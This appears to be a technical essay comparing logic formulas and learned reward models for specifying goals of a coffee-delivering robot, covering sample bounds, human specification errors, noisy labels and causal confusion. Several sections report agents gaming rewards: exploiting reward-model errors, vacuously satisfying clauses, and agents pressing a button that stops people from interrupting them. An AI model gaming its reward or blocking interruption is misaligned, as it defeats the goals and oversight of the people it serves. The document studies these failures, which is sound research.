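Hurley and colleagues suggested that software could find the revealing cases and show them to people. The equivalence test makes this possible because it produces a sequence on which two formulas disagree. Someone who isn't sure whether the order matters in the coffee goal can just say whether a robot that visits the office and then the coffee machine has done its job, without comparing the formulas.

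*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that works this way. The tool starts with several candidate formulas, shows the user examples on which they differ, and usually drops a candidate after two answers that count against it. Participants, who were not assumed to know LTL, reached the correct formula in 56% of cases (84 of 150). In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote correct formulas for the same descriptions in 43% and 44% of cases. But choosing among candidates that include the right answer is easier than writing a formula, and only one of the three descriptions showed a clear difference.

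Their experiments on two other formal languages are better evidence, because everyone had the same candidates. The first used regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. For a rule about the letters in even positions, 22% of participants with only a list of candidates chose correctly, compared with 60% and 72% in the two groups that judged examples. For a date format, 26% of those with only the list noticed that every candidate was wrong, compared with about two thirds of those who judged examples. On the other two patterns, the gains were smaller and mostly not significant. On access rules for computer systems, the groups that judged examples scored 14 to 30 points higher, though not every difference was significant. People often got the wrong result even with the tool.

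A defender of formulas can also reply that people can at least test a readable formula clause by clause. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to requirements for systems such as aircraft and medical ventilators. A language model splits each requirement into parts and proposes several readings of each. The user then judges short examples that involve only the facts relevant to one part, and each answer removes about half of the remaining readings. No requirement took more than 11 examples, whereas an older method that compared whole formulas needed up to 93. These counts come from simulated users who always answered correctly, so they measure the number of questions but not how well people would answer them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), which learns LTLf formulas from similar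 questions, also leaves a study with human users to future work.

An engineer can still test "never break a plant" separately from "coffee, then office", and a wrong answer shows which clause to repair. A reward model has no separate clauses, so a failed probe reveals a mistake without showing where it is. But clauses that pass their tests separately can still conflict when combined, although the search for an accepting path would catch this. A run can also satisfy a clause without ever testing it.

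Testing the clauses also can't reveal a missing clause. If nobody thought of spilled coffee, the examples won't have a label for it, and users will approve them. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example executions next to the specification. If these were videos of the robot instead of lists of labels, users would have a chance to see the spill.

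## What each approach costs in human answers and in experience

Training a coffee robot takes both human answers and steps in the environment. The answers determine what the robot should do, and the steps teach it how. Even with a perfect formula for the task, the robot may still need a million steps to learn the way to the office. It can't learn from practice alone whether its owners mind a broken plant more than a late coffee.

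### How many answers a goal requires

The coffee automaton has four states and reads four labels (c, o, d or none). Suppose a learner knows only this, and that each state either accepts or rejects. The transition table has 16 entries with four possible values each, so there are $4^{16}$ tables, and there are $2^4$ ways to mark the states. Renaming the three states other than the starting state changes nothing, so the learner can divide by $3!$:

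$$\frac{4^{16}\cdot 2^4}{3!}\approx 2^{33.4}.$$

That is about 11 billion machines. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which means that it can at best halve the number of candidates, so telling all of them apart takes at least 34 answers. (Some of these machines compute the same function, for instance because they differ only in a state that no sequence of labels reaches. Counting functions instead of machines removes roughly a quarter of the total and lowers the minimum by at most one answer.)

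The minimum number of answers grows much more slowly than the number of machines. It is 92 with eight states. It is 66 with four states and eight labels, where there are eight labels because c, o and d can be true together.

People sometimes pick the worse run, so each answer carries less than one bit of information. If they pick the better run 90% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of answers needed for the four-state machine rises from 34 to 63. If they pick it 75% of the time, the minimum is about 180.

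Badly chosen questions require far more human answers. Suppose an untrained robot delivers coffee in 1% of its runs. About 98% of random pairs then contain two failures, and a forced choice between two failures reveals nothing about an accept-or-reject goal, so getting 34 useful comparisons takes about 1,700 in total. Algorithms that choose their own questions, such as REMAP, keep the number of questions polynomial in the size of the machine. However, fitting a preference automaton to existing comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

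The studies with human raters described earlier used a few hundred comparisons: 300 for the double backflip and 350 for the paths around obstacles. The researchers collected that many, but fewer might have worked. These counts are also hard to compare with the minimum of 34, because the reward models did not start from a list of small machines and ready-made labels. The backflip model had to learn what a rotation looks like in the robot's measurements, as well as how many rotations to reward.

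Writing a formula requires no human comparisons, but it does require an expert and a labelling function. The expert may also be wrong. In the two studies mentioned above, people trained in LTL wrote the correct formula less than half the time. It is therefore worth asking people some questions even when the goal is written as a formula, and a few may be enough. If a language model proposes 16 candidate formulas and one of them is right, the answers to four well-chosen questions can identify it.

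### Goals that no fixed amount of practice covers

Theorists usually judge how much experience an algorithm needs by a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm must then find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps it takes can depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the goal and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

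The impossibility result of Yang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is one half of the theorem that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if, for some fixed number $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the goal. "No broken plant now or at the next step" meets this condition with $H=2$. "Eventually reach the office" does not, because a robot that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive. "Never break a plant" does not either, because a robot that has broken no plants so far may still break one later.

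The argument uses two environments that a learner can easily confuse. In an office version, a robot stands at a closed door with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability $p$, and each press of the other permanently jams it with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The opening button is on the left in one building and on the right in the other. If the goal is to get inside eventually, the best policy is to keep pressing the opening button, which works with probability 1, while a robot that keeps pressing the other button never gets in.

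Let $p$ be 1/10,000 and let the robot practise for 1,000 presses. As with the rarely broken plant earlier, there is a 90% chance that it has seen nothing happen. It then has no evidence about which building it is in, and any rule for choosing a button is right at most half the time in at least one of the buildings. Its overall chance of finding a good policy there is at most 55%. In general, the number of samples $N$ must satisfy

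$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a failure probability of 10%, that is about 16,000 presses if $p$ is 1/10,000 and 1.6 million if $p$ is 1/1,000,000. Since the robot does not know $p$, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough for every building.

The full proof shows that every LTL goal without such an $H$ has the same problem. Each of these goals has a loop that gives one verdict if the robot stays in it forever, and an exit that reverses the verdict no matter when the robot takes it. Yang and colleagues label the states of the two environments to match the loop and the exit, so that learning the goal requires finding the right button.

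Even the coffee goal falls in the unfavorable class, because its runs are finite but have no maximum length. The robot's task in the product is therefore to reach the "delivered" state eventually. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that LTLf goals generally take this form.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved a narrower result, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety goals, such as "never break a plant". Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the two-button problem, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. As $p$ fell, the number of steps they needed to find a near-optimal policy in 90% of attempts rose steeply.

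These theorems rule out a guarantee in advance, but a robot can still learn, because if it keeps trying both buttons and starts again whenever the door jams, it will eventually see the door open.

### What a deadline or a discount changes

If the robot has a deadline of 1,000 presses, the opening button gets it inside in time in 9.5% of runs, and the other button never does. A designer with a tolerance of 0.1 can accept either policy, so it doesn't matter if the robot confuses the buttons. A designer with a tolerance of 0.01 needs the robot to practice more, but can calculate a sufficient amount of practice from the deadline and the tolerance without knowing $p$. An effect too rare to show up in that much practice is also too rare to make much difference before the deadline.

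Discounting has a similar effect because late events hardly count. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalized this in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective, which gives each run a score, is uniformly continuous if for every $\varepsilon$ there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs that agree on their first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable, because an algorithm can ignore everything after step $H$ and apply a known method for finite runs. If a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy, it can compute $H$ too.

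Reward machines with discounting meet this condition. If no single reward is larger than 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the rewards after step $H$ change the return by at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 steps for $\gamma=0.9$, 917 for $\gamma=0.99$ and about 11,500 for $\gamma=0.999$.

A learnable goal may still need a very large number of samples, because this definition of PAC learning, unlike many others, does not require that number to grow only polynomially. The proof treats every history as a separate state. On a floor with 108 squares and four moves, that makes about $10^{174}$ formal histories of 66 steps. An engineer who has the reward machine can avoid this by learning on the product, which has only 216 pairs of a square and a memory state.

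Discounting also changes the goal. Suppose a long detour always delivers the coffee after 20 steps, while a shortcut delivers it after two steps half the time and breaks a plant otherwise. Under the formula, the detour is better because it succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.5 for the shortcut. But if the robot receives a reward of 1 for the delivery and the discount factor is 0.9, the detour is worth 0.14 and the shortcut 0.45. A discount factor of 0.99 makes the 20-step detour worth more than the shortcut, but a 100-step detour would still be worth less. Alur and colleagues prove that for a goal of the form "eventually", no discounted reward that depends on history, including a reward machine, gives the right optimal policy for all transition probabilities.

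Alur and colleagues give reward machines that exactly match "eventually" and "always" goals when the agent maximises the undiscounted long-run average reward per step. But they also show that such averages, like the goals themselves, can change completely after an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities, which makes PAC learning impossible. The same small change alters a discounted return only slightly.

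Engineers can make learning easier by accepting a return that matches the formula less closely. In the scheme for endless goals described earlier, the reward $r$ for an accepting state also sets the discount factors. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that schemes of this type are PAC-learnable for any fixed discount factors. But the return approaches the formula's verdict only as $r$ shrinks, and a smaller $r$ means a longer horizon. For an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is about 460 steps at $r=0.1$, 46,000 at $r=0.01$ and 4.6 million at $r=0.001$.

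### What it helps to know about the environment

An engineer can keep the original goal and regain a guarantee by knowing something about the environment, such as a lower limit on the probabilities of its possible transitions. Suppose that limit is 1/100. If a button has had no effect in 459 presses, the robot can conclude that it does nothing, because the chance of 459 presses without an effect would be less than 1% if the button could have one. Without the limit, the robot could not draw this conclusion from 459 presses.

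Such a limit may still leave an absurd budget. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure how quickly an environment reveals its long-run behaviour by its recurrence time $T$. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of $T$ steps has entered a group of states that it will never leave and has visited each state in the group twice. An algorithm that knows $T$ needs a number of samples that is polynomial in $T$ and the other quantities. If the engineer knows only the smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$ and the number of states $|S|$, the available bound is

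$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/2)}{\ln\!\left(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}.$$

For ten states, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 600 billion steps. Most ten-state environments need far fewer steps, but the engineer would have to know that theirs is one of them.

Recent work looks for weaker assumptions. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, use the expected conditional distance, which measures how long it takes on average to reach the target. If this distance is small, a learner can replace "eventually" with a deadline and lose little. They extend the idea to games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it, and show that a polynomial number of samples is enough. The two players have to cooperate while they learn, since otherwise one could end every practice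 round early and the other would learn nothing useful. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds for goals that require returning to certain states repeatedly under a constraint. It assumes a simulator that can sample any action in any state, which a robot in a real office does not have.

Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm does not need to know $p_{\min}$, but it comes with no bound on how long learning takes. It works in stages, using 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on as estimates of $p_{\min}$ and reducing the tolerance and the failure probability at the same pace. If the true value is 1/10,000, the estimate is low enough from stage 14 onwards. There are finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap,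 any such policy that is near-optimal must be optimal. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

The learner cannot tell when it has found the right policy, and a robot may have that policy long before anyone can prove it. Across nine standard benchmarks, the success rate of the learned policies settled at a median of stage 2. On one of these benchmarks, the upper and lower bounds that could confirm the result began to close only around stage 16.

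Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure what the agent loses while it is still learning. If the best policy satisfies the formula with probability $v^*$ and the policy in episode $k$ does so with probability $v_k$, the regret after $K$ episodes is

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-v_k).$$

For goals of the form "reach this and avoid that", the algorithm's regret over $K$ episodes grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The algorithm reduces other LTL goals to this form by first learning which transitions are possible. It needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities, as expected from the impossibility theorem.

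### Guarantees for comparisons

Learning from comparisons has a similar guarantee. In the setting of Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, the agent runs two policies for $H$ steps each in every round, and receives one bit that tells it which run was better. The answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the score

$$s(\tau)=\langle \phi(\tau), w\rangle,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ features of the whole trajectory $\tau$, and $w$ contains an unknown weight for each feature. A feature can depend on history. For example, it can be 1 if the robot visited the office after the coffee machine and 0 otherwise. Regret is now the difference in score between the best policy and the average of the two policies that the agent ran, summed over the rounds.

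If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the regret after $T$ rounds grows as $d\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms and constants. If it has to learn them as well, the main theorem gives

$$R_T \le \tilde O\!\left(\kappa d\sqrt{T}+H^{3/2}\sqrt{|S||A|dTH}+H|S|\sqrt{|A|dTH}\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. (The abstract lists different terms for this case, but they also grow with $\sqrt T$.) The first term is the price of learning what people want, and the other two are the price of learning how the environment works. Each round uses up one human answer and $2H$ steps, so this method spends both budgets at a fixed rate.

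The factor $\kappa$ depends on how far apart two scores can be. It is about 22 if the scores can differ by up to 3 and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. When one run is far better than another, people choose it almost every time, so their answers give little information about how much better it is.

Pacchiano and colleagues make the strong assumption that the agent knows all the features in advance, along with limits on the size of the features and the weights. The agent learns how much people care about "office after coffee", but someone has to tell it to track the order, which a reward model with memory is supposed to discover itself. The analysis counts rounds but not computing time, though in every round the algorithm must compare candidate policies with all other history-dependent policies to choose two. The work is purely theoretical, so it does not show how many answers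 real people would have to give.

This result differs from the impossibility theorem for LTL because it assumes a finite horizon, not because preferences are easier to learn than logic. Every run in *Dueling RL* ends after $H$ steps, and a formula about the first $H$ steps is PAC-learnable too. Numerical rewards, including learned ones, also lose their guarantee when the horizon is infinite and nothing is discounted. Perez and colleagues give the example of an agent that should stay in its starting state forever. An engineer can write this goal as an LTL formula or as a reward of 1 for each step in that state, averaged over an endless run. In both versions, the number of samples needed depends on how rarely the wrong action has an effect.

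Preference methods produce goals that are easier to learn because people can only judge clips that end, but this also limits what their answers can cover. Suppose a robot breaks a plant once a day on average. If raters compare 300 pairs of three-second clips, they see half an hour of behaviour, and there is a 98% chance that no rater sees a plant break. An engineer can write a formula that forbids the robot from ever breaking a plant, although no fixed amount of practice guarantees that the robot will learn to satisfy it. A formula that forbids breaking a plant in the next 1,000 steps is learnable, but it permits the robot to break one at step 1,001.

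## How each approach goes wrong

A robot can have enough human answers and enough practice and still do the wrong thing. The mistake can arise when people say what they want, when a detector or network interprets what happened, or when the robot searches for the highest-scoring behaviour.

### Writing the wrong formula

At a research talk on robot planning, the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) to study how people read and write LTL, in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students answered questions and wrote new ones for each other, and the team kept the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings. The next three rounds put these or similar questions to 57 students, then 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, then 11 students who explained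 their reasoning aloud.

| Group | Errors in turning English into LTL | Errors in turning LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students | 47% | 24% |

The questions were chosen to be difficult, so these rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes with ordinary formulas. But every group made about twice as many errors when writing formulas as when reading them, and the written formula determines the robot's reward.

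The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always" ($G$). "Whenever someone orders coffee, it arrives" should be $G(\text{order} \rightarrow F\,\text{coffee})$. Without the $G$, the formula covers only an order placed at the first step, and the robot may ignore every later one. When reading formulas, nine of the 11 students in the last round forgot that the second part of "until" ($U$) has to happen at some point. Someone who forgets this would think that $\neg\text{delete}\ U\ \text{approve}$ permits an email agent to wait forever without deleting anything.

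Another error is directly about history. Asked to write that a light is on in exactly one step, some participants wrote the equivalent of

$$F(c \wedge X\,G\,\neg c).$$

A coffee robot that visits the machine three times satisfies this formula, because no visit follows the third, even though the formula seems to mean "visit the machine once and never again". The people who wrote it assumed that $F$ picks out the first visit, but it can refer to any visit. A correct version is $F\,c \wedge G(c \rightarrow \neg X\,F\,c)$. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. The error can go unnoticed for a long time, because a robot that gains nothing from extra visits will usually make only one.

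People also make mistakes in simpler specification languages. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people without AI expertise videos of a robot and asked them to specify a task that would produce the same behaviour. Each person did this in two ways, by listing the facts that should be true at the end (a goal) and by giving points for taking certain actions when certain facts were true (a reward). The goals were wrong in 82% of cases and the rewards in 53%.

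Most of the wrong goals included a condition that was true only partway through the task. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. They were describing a history in a language that can describe only a final state. LTL can express such conditions, as in $F(\text{holding} \wedge F\,\text{put down})$, so the 82% is weak evidence of how non-experts would do with temporal formulas.

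The gap between goals and rewards also disappeared in two follow-ups. When the videos highlighted facts that had stopped being true, 27% of the goals and 33% of the rewards were wrong, though only five people took part. In a version with points for facts alone, a third of the goals and a third of the rewards were wrong. In the main study, 87% of participants found goals easier to specify, and participants spent nearly twice as long on the rewards. How easy a method felt was therefore a poor guide to whether they had used it correctly.

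### Misreading what a choice means

Raters who compare clips avoid these errors because they write nothing down. The designer of the reward model has to decide what their choices mean instead. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose the alternative mentioned earlier, that people judge a clip by its regret, or shortfall from the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_H$ is

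$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t + V^*(s_H)\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return the agent can still get from state $s$.

Suppose every move on the office floor costs the coffee robot 1 point and the run ends at the delivery. From (4, 6) without coffee, the robot needs four moves, so $V^*=-4$. One clip shows it stepping left to the coffee machine and back. Another shows it stepping right to an empty square and back. Both clips cost 2 points and end on the same square, so a model based on total reward predicts that people have no preference. But the first robot now has coffee and needs only two more moves, while the second still needs four. Their regrets are

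$$-4-(-2-2)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -4-(-2-4)=2,$$

so the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 88% of the time.

If people do choose that way, a model that assumes choices depend on total reward can fit them only by giving the first clip 2 extra points. Those points would most naturally go on the step onto the coffee machine. If other moves earn nothing, the agent can then step on and off the machine forever, collecting 2 points on every second move and never delivering any coffee. A reward model with memory could reward only the first cup, but the clips provide no evidence for that limit unless they also show second visits.

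The choices also don't determine what reward the other moves should have. Adding the same number to the reward for every move raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same, but the best behaviour may change. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. If it gains 1 point per step instead, it does best by staying away from the goal. Giving all runs the same length removes this problem. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons made according to regret, their model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies, whereas the usual model can fail in several situations even with unlimited data.

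The researchers tested both assumptions on 1,812 choices by 50 people in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted the choices better and tended to produce better policies. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the usual model, and without it that model's policies did worse than moving at random. One feature of the setting favoured regret: participants had learned the map and what each kind of square cost in dollars. Raters who don't know where the coffee machine is can't tell whether a clip brought the robot closer to a delivery.

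### One false label

Even a correct formula can give the wrong reward if the labels are wrong. Suppose the detector reports "at the coffee machine" on an ordinary square. The coffee automaton moves to "has coffee", and no later label can take it back to "no coffee". The robot can then walk into the office empty-handed and earn the full reward. If the detector wrongly reports a broken plant, the automaton stays in "plant broken", and the robot can't earn a reward for the rest of the run. If the detector misses a visit to the coffee machine, it does less harm, because the robot can go back.

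If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a 50-step run has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Some errors are also predictable. If the detector always classifies a brown cabinet as a coffee machine, an agent can learn to visit the cabinet.

One remedy is to keep a probability for each automaton state, as RM-VLM does. Parac and colleagues work through the coffee task with a detector that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the robot is at a machine. Two of the 108 squares have coffee machines, so when the detector reports one, the probability that it is really there is

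$$\frac{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\cdot\frac{2}{108}+0.01\cdot\frac{106}{108}}\approx 0.65.$$

False alarms are rare on any one square, but squares without a machine outnumber those with one 53 to 1. The agent should therefore assign a probability of 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee", whereas an ordinary automaton would treat the coffee as certain.

False labels also cause trouble for programs that learn the machine itself from experience, because a single wrong label can make a correct machine appear wrong. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) introduced Prob-IRM for this problem in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* and tested it in grid worlds. The 2026 version also handles continuous environments. It draws ten plausible label sequences from each run and looks for a small machine that fits most of them, giving more weight to sequences that come up often. It can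 leave rare sequences unexplained, since they may come from sensor errors. When the machine's outputs differ too much from how runs actually ended, the program learns a new machine.

In the main tests on the coffee task, Parac and colleagues made only the coffee detector unreliable. Agents that learned their reward machine with Prob-IRM did as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine, though they took longer to train. An earlier method that treats every label as correct worked with perfect labels but did much worse with noisy ones, and agents with a recurrent network never solved the task consistently. When all the detectors were noisy, the learned machine beat the handwritten one, because small probabilities of a false "delivered" built up more slowly in it.

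The researchers had agents visit a series of places in order, with detections that were right 80% of the time. Performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because fewer successful runs were free of labelling errors as the sequences got longer. Coffee machines are rare, with only two among 108 squares, so a detector has to be about 99.5% accurate for 80% of its reports of them to be right.

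Prob-IRM assumes that someone can always tell the program whether a run succeeded, failed or is unfinished. It also treats detections at different steps as independent evidence. If the same reflection triggers a false reading from the 99% detector three steps in a row, the agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 96%, although the repeated readings add almost no new evidence.

### The right answers for the wrong reason

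A reward model doesn't depend on such detectors, but it has to learn which of the robot's measurements matter. It may learn to rely on one that was only correlated with success in the training runs, an error called causal confusion.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks. A program that knew the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons, so shortage of data and human error can't explain the results. They then trained one set of agents on the learned rewards and another on the true ones:

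| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training runs for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores to lower values of the spoon's position relative to the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. While the spoon is in front of the mouth, both measures fall as it moves closer. Once it has passed the mouth, the distance grows again but the relative position keeps falling, so the model gave its highest scores to a spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, removing measurements unrelated to the true reward greatly improved the results.

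These reward models had no memory, but a model with memory can make the same mistake in more ways. If every training run that fetches coffee first is also longer than the runs that skip it, a recurrent network can fit the comparisons by counting steps. The robot would then learn to take extra steps on its way to the office.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$, and the reward model turns the trajectory into a list $\phi$ of the same length. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

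$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training makes the score from $\phi_{\parallel}$ account for the choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the scores from $\phi_{\perp}$ to be equal for the two trajectories, so that nothing else can account for the preference.

In one test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. A model trained on that task alone reached 98% accuracy on similar comparisons but 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. Adding a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised accuracy with the swapped colours to 60%, and adding reasons as well raised it to 82%. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still produced 78%. In a larger experiment, however, a simpler way of using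 the reasons did better on one of the four tasks.

A program generated both the choices and the reasons, and the reason always named the feature that mattered. People may leave out part of their reason or make one up afterwards. The method also computes $\phi$ by adding up separate codes for each step, so it can't learn the coffee goal from positions and moves alone. The two robots that make the same six moves in a different order have the same $\phi$. The reason "because it got the coffee first" can't help the model tell them apart, because $\phi$ doesn't represent the order of the steps.

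### Satisfying a clause without testing it

Even if the formula and the labels are correct, a robot that must bring coffee after every order can satisfy $G(\text{order} \rightarrow F\,\text{coffee})$ by staying where it never hears an order. This is called vacuous satisfaction. The formula holds only because no order ever triggers the requirement to bring coffee.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measures how often this happens by asking whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if coffee were impossible. The clause would then become $G\,\neg\text{order}$. Runs without orders would still pass, and runs in which the robot answered an order would fail. If $\varphi$ is the original formula and $\varphi'$ is the stricter one, the vacuity of policy $\pi$ is

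$$V(\pi)=\Pr_\pi(\text{run satisfies }\varphi' \mid \text{run satisfies }\varphi).$$

If 80 runs succeed and 60 of them contain no orders, vacuity is 0.75.

The main experiment uses a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. If it steps on an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. One eight-move route passes over both squares. Another avoids the activation square and so satisfies the formula vacuously, but earns the same task reward. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a reward paid only for satisfying the formula. Of these, 44 had higher vacuity than the average of comparable agents, and the mean excess was 0.24. Adding reward shaping lowered vacuity instead, with a mean difference of −0.17. The ordinary task reward made no clear difference.

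In a taxi task, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have required a trip for maintenance, so their perfect records on the maintenance clause didn't show whether they would make the trip. On the office floor, the agents avoided the decorations even when their reward didn't include them, because going around them added no distance. An engineer who credited the clause about decorations with this behaviour would be wrong, and the agents might go through the decorations on a floor where that was the shortest route.

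People sometimes want the robot to avoid the condition. A robot that never breaks a plant is better than one that breaks plants and cleans up afterwards. Bacchiani recommends preferring policies that exercise the clause, or adding tests that force the condition to occur. The tests are safer because they show whether the robot can respond, but don't encourage it to cause the condition itself.

An engineer might also delete the clause and retrain to see whether the behaviour changes. Bacchiani proves that this can mislead, because a policy that always satisfies the full formula also satisfies the formula without the clause. It earns the maximum reward in both cases, so any difference between the two agents may be chance. Of 4,526 parts of formulas in 173 published specifications, only 631 passed even a basic check of whether weakening them would be a meaningful experiment. Training agents on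 incompatible demands works better. When one group had to visit the activation square and another had to avoid it, their behaviour differed clearly.

Formulas change behaviour even when the task reward encourages what they forbid. In a task where an agent can press a button that stops people from interrupting it, 47 of 50 agents trained on the task reward pressed it, while none trained on a formula forbidding this did. But a formula also has to produce a reward the agent can learn from. On two harder grids, no agent rewarded only for full success found a policy that satisfied the formula, even with up to two million practice runs, while every agent with reward shaping did.

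All of these environments were small enough for exact calculation. The only evidence that the type of reward changes vacuity comes from the grid with the reset square. It is still unknown how common the problem is in larger systems.

### Chasing the reward model's mistakes

An agent that receives a reward of 1 for satisfying a formula has nothing more to gain once it always succeeds. A reward model usually has no such ceiling, so the agent keeps looking for behaviour with a higher score, and the highest scores may be mistakes. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, the learned reward gave 277 points to the agent trained on it and 124 to the agent trained on the true reward. The true reward gave them −27 and 129 respectively. The learning algorithm was not at fault, since it found behaviour that the reward model rated more than twice as highly as proper feeding.

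High test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test comparisons resembled the training comparisons, and hardly any of them showed a spoon behind someone's head. The agent's search led it to situations where nobody had checked the model.

Recent results show that reward models still fail on unfamiliar data. When Hwang and colleagues gave their standard model images instead of exact measurements, its accuracy on picking up the larger cube was 83% with the familiar colours and 17% with the colours swapped. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model had learned to prefer the wrong cube. Training on four tasks, with reasons for the choices, raised accuracy after the swap to 96%. However, their agents learned from stored trajectories, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent is free to search for the reward model's errors. The mathematics model mentioned earlier was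 free to do so, and its answers got worse late in training.

When a goal depends on history, a sequence can be unfamiliar to a learned preference model even if every step in it is familiar. A model trained on three-second clips may have to score a ten-minute run, and its memory may take on values it never had in training. Li and Cotterell's transformers, for example, could not tell even counts from odd ones on sequences longer than those in their training data. If a preference model made such errors on long runs, an agent could raise its score by making the run longer.

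The usual defence is to show people the agent's latest behaviour and retrain the reward model. This works if raters see the bad behaviour and recognise it. A spoon behind someone's head is obvious in a video, but a second trip to the coffee machine may be outside the clip. Vacuous satisfaction is harder to notice, because the robot does nothing visibly wrong until it ignores an order.

### Half a cup of coffee

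If nobody specifies that the robot shouldn't spill, the model checker counts the delivery of a half-empty cup as a success and the monitor raises no alarm, because the labels c, o and d are the same for a full cup and a half-empty one. If the reward is discounted, a faster delivery is worth more, so the agent may learn to hurry and spill. The vacuity test can't detect the missing rule because it examines only clauses that exist. The spill is noticed only when an engineer watches a video of the robot or someone receives the cup.

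A rater providing comparisons for a reward model might notice the problem before the robot is in use. In the study by Tien and colleagues, the reward model for feeding correctly gave spilling food a lower score than feeding the person, but it was trained on comparisons that came from a true reward rather than from human raters.

Raters of the coffee robot would need to compare two deliveries before spills could affect their choices. The untrained robot mentioned earlier delivers coffee in only 1% of its runs, so there is only a 3% chance that 350 random pairs include even one such pair. Spills would start to affect the raters' choices only later, if they kept comparing clips as the robot improved. Even then, if fast robots spill and slow ones don't, the model might wrongly learn that people like slow robots.

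Once someone has noticed the omission, the formula is easier to repair. The engineer adds a proposition s for "spilled", builds a detector for it and adds the clause $G\,\neg s$. The automaton still needs only four states, because a spill can lead to the same failure state as a broken plant. A program can confirm that the old and new automata agree on every run without a spill, which would show that the repair changed nothing else. The agent then has to retrain with the new reward.

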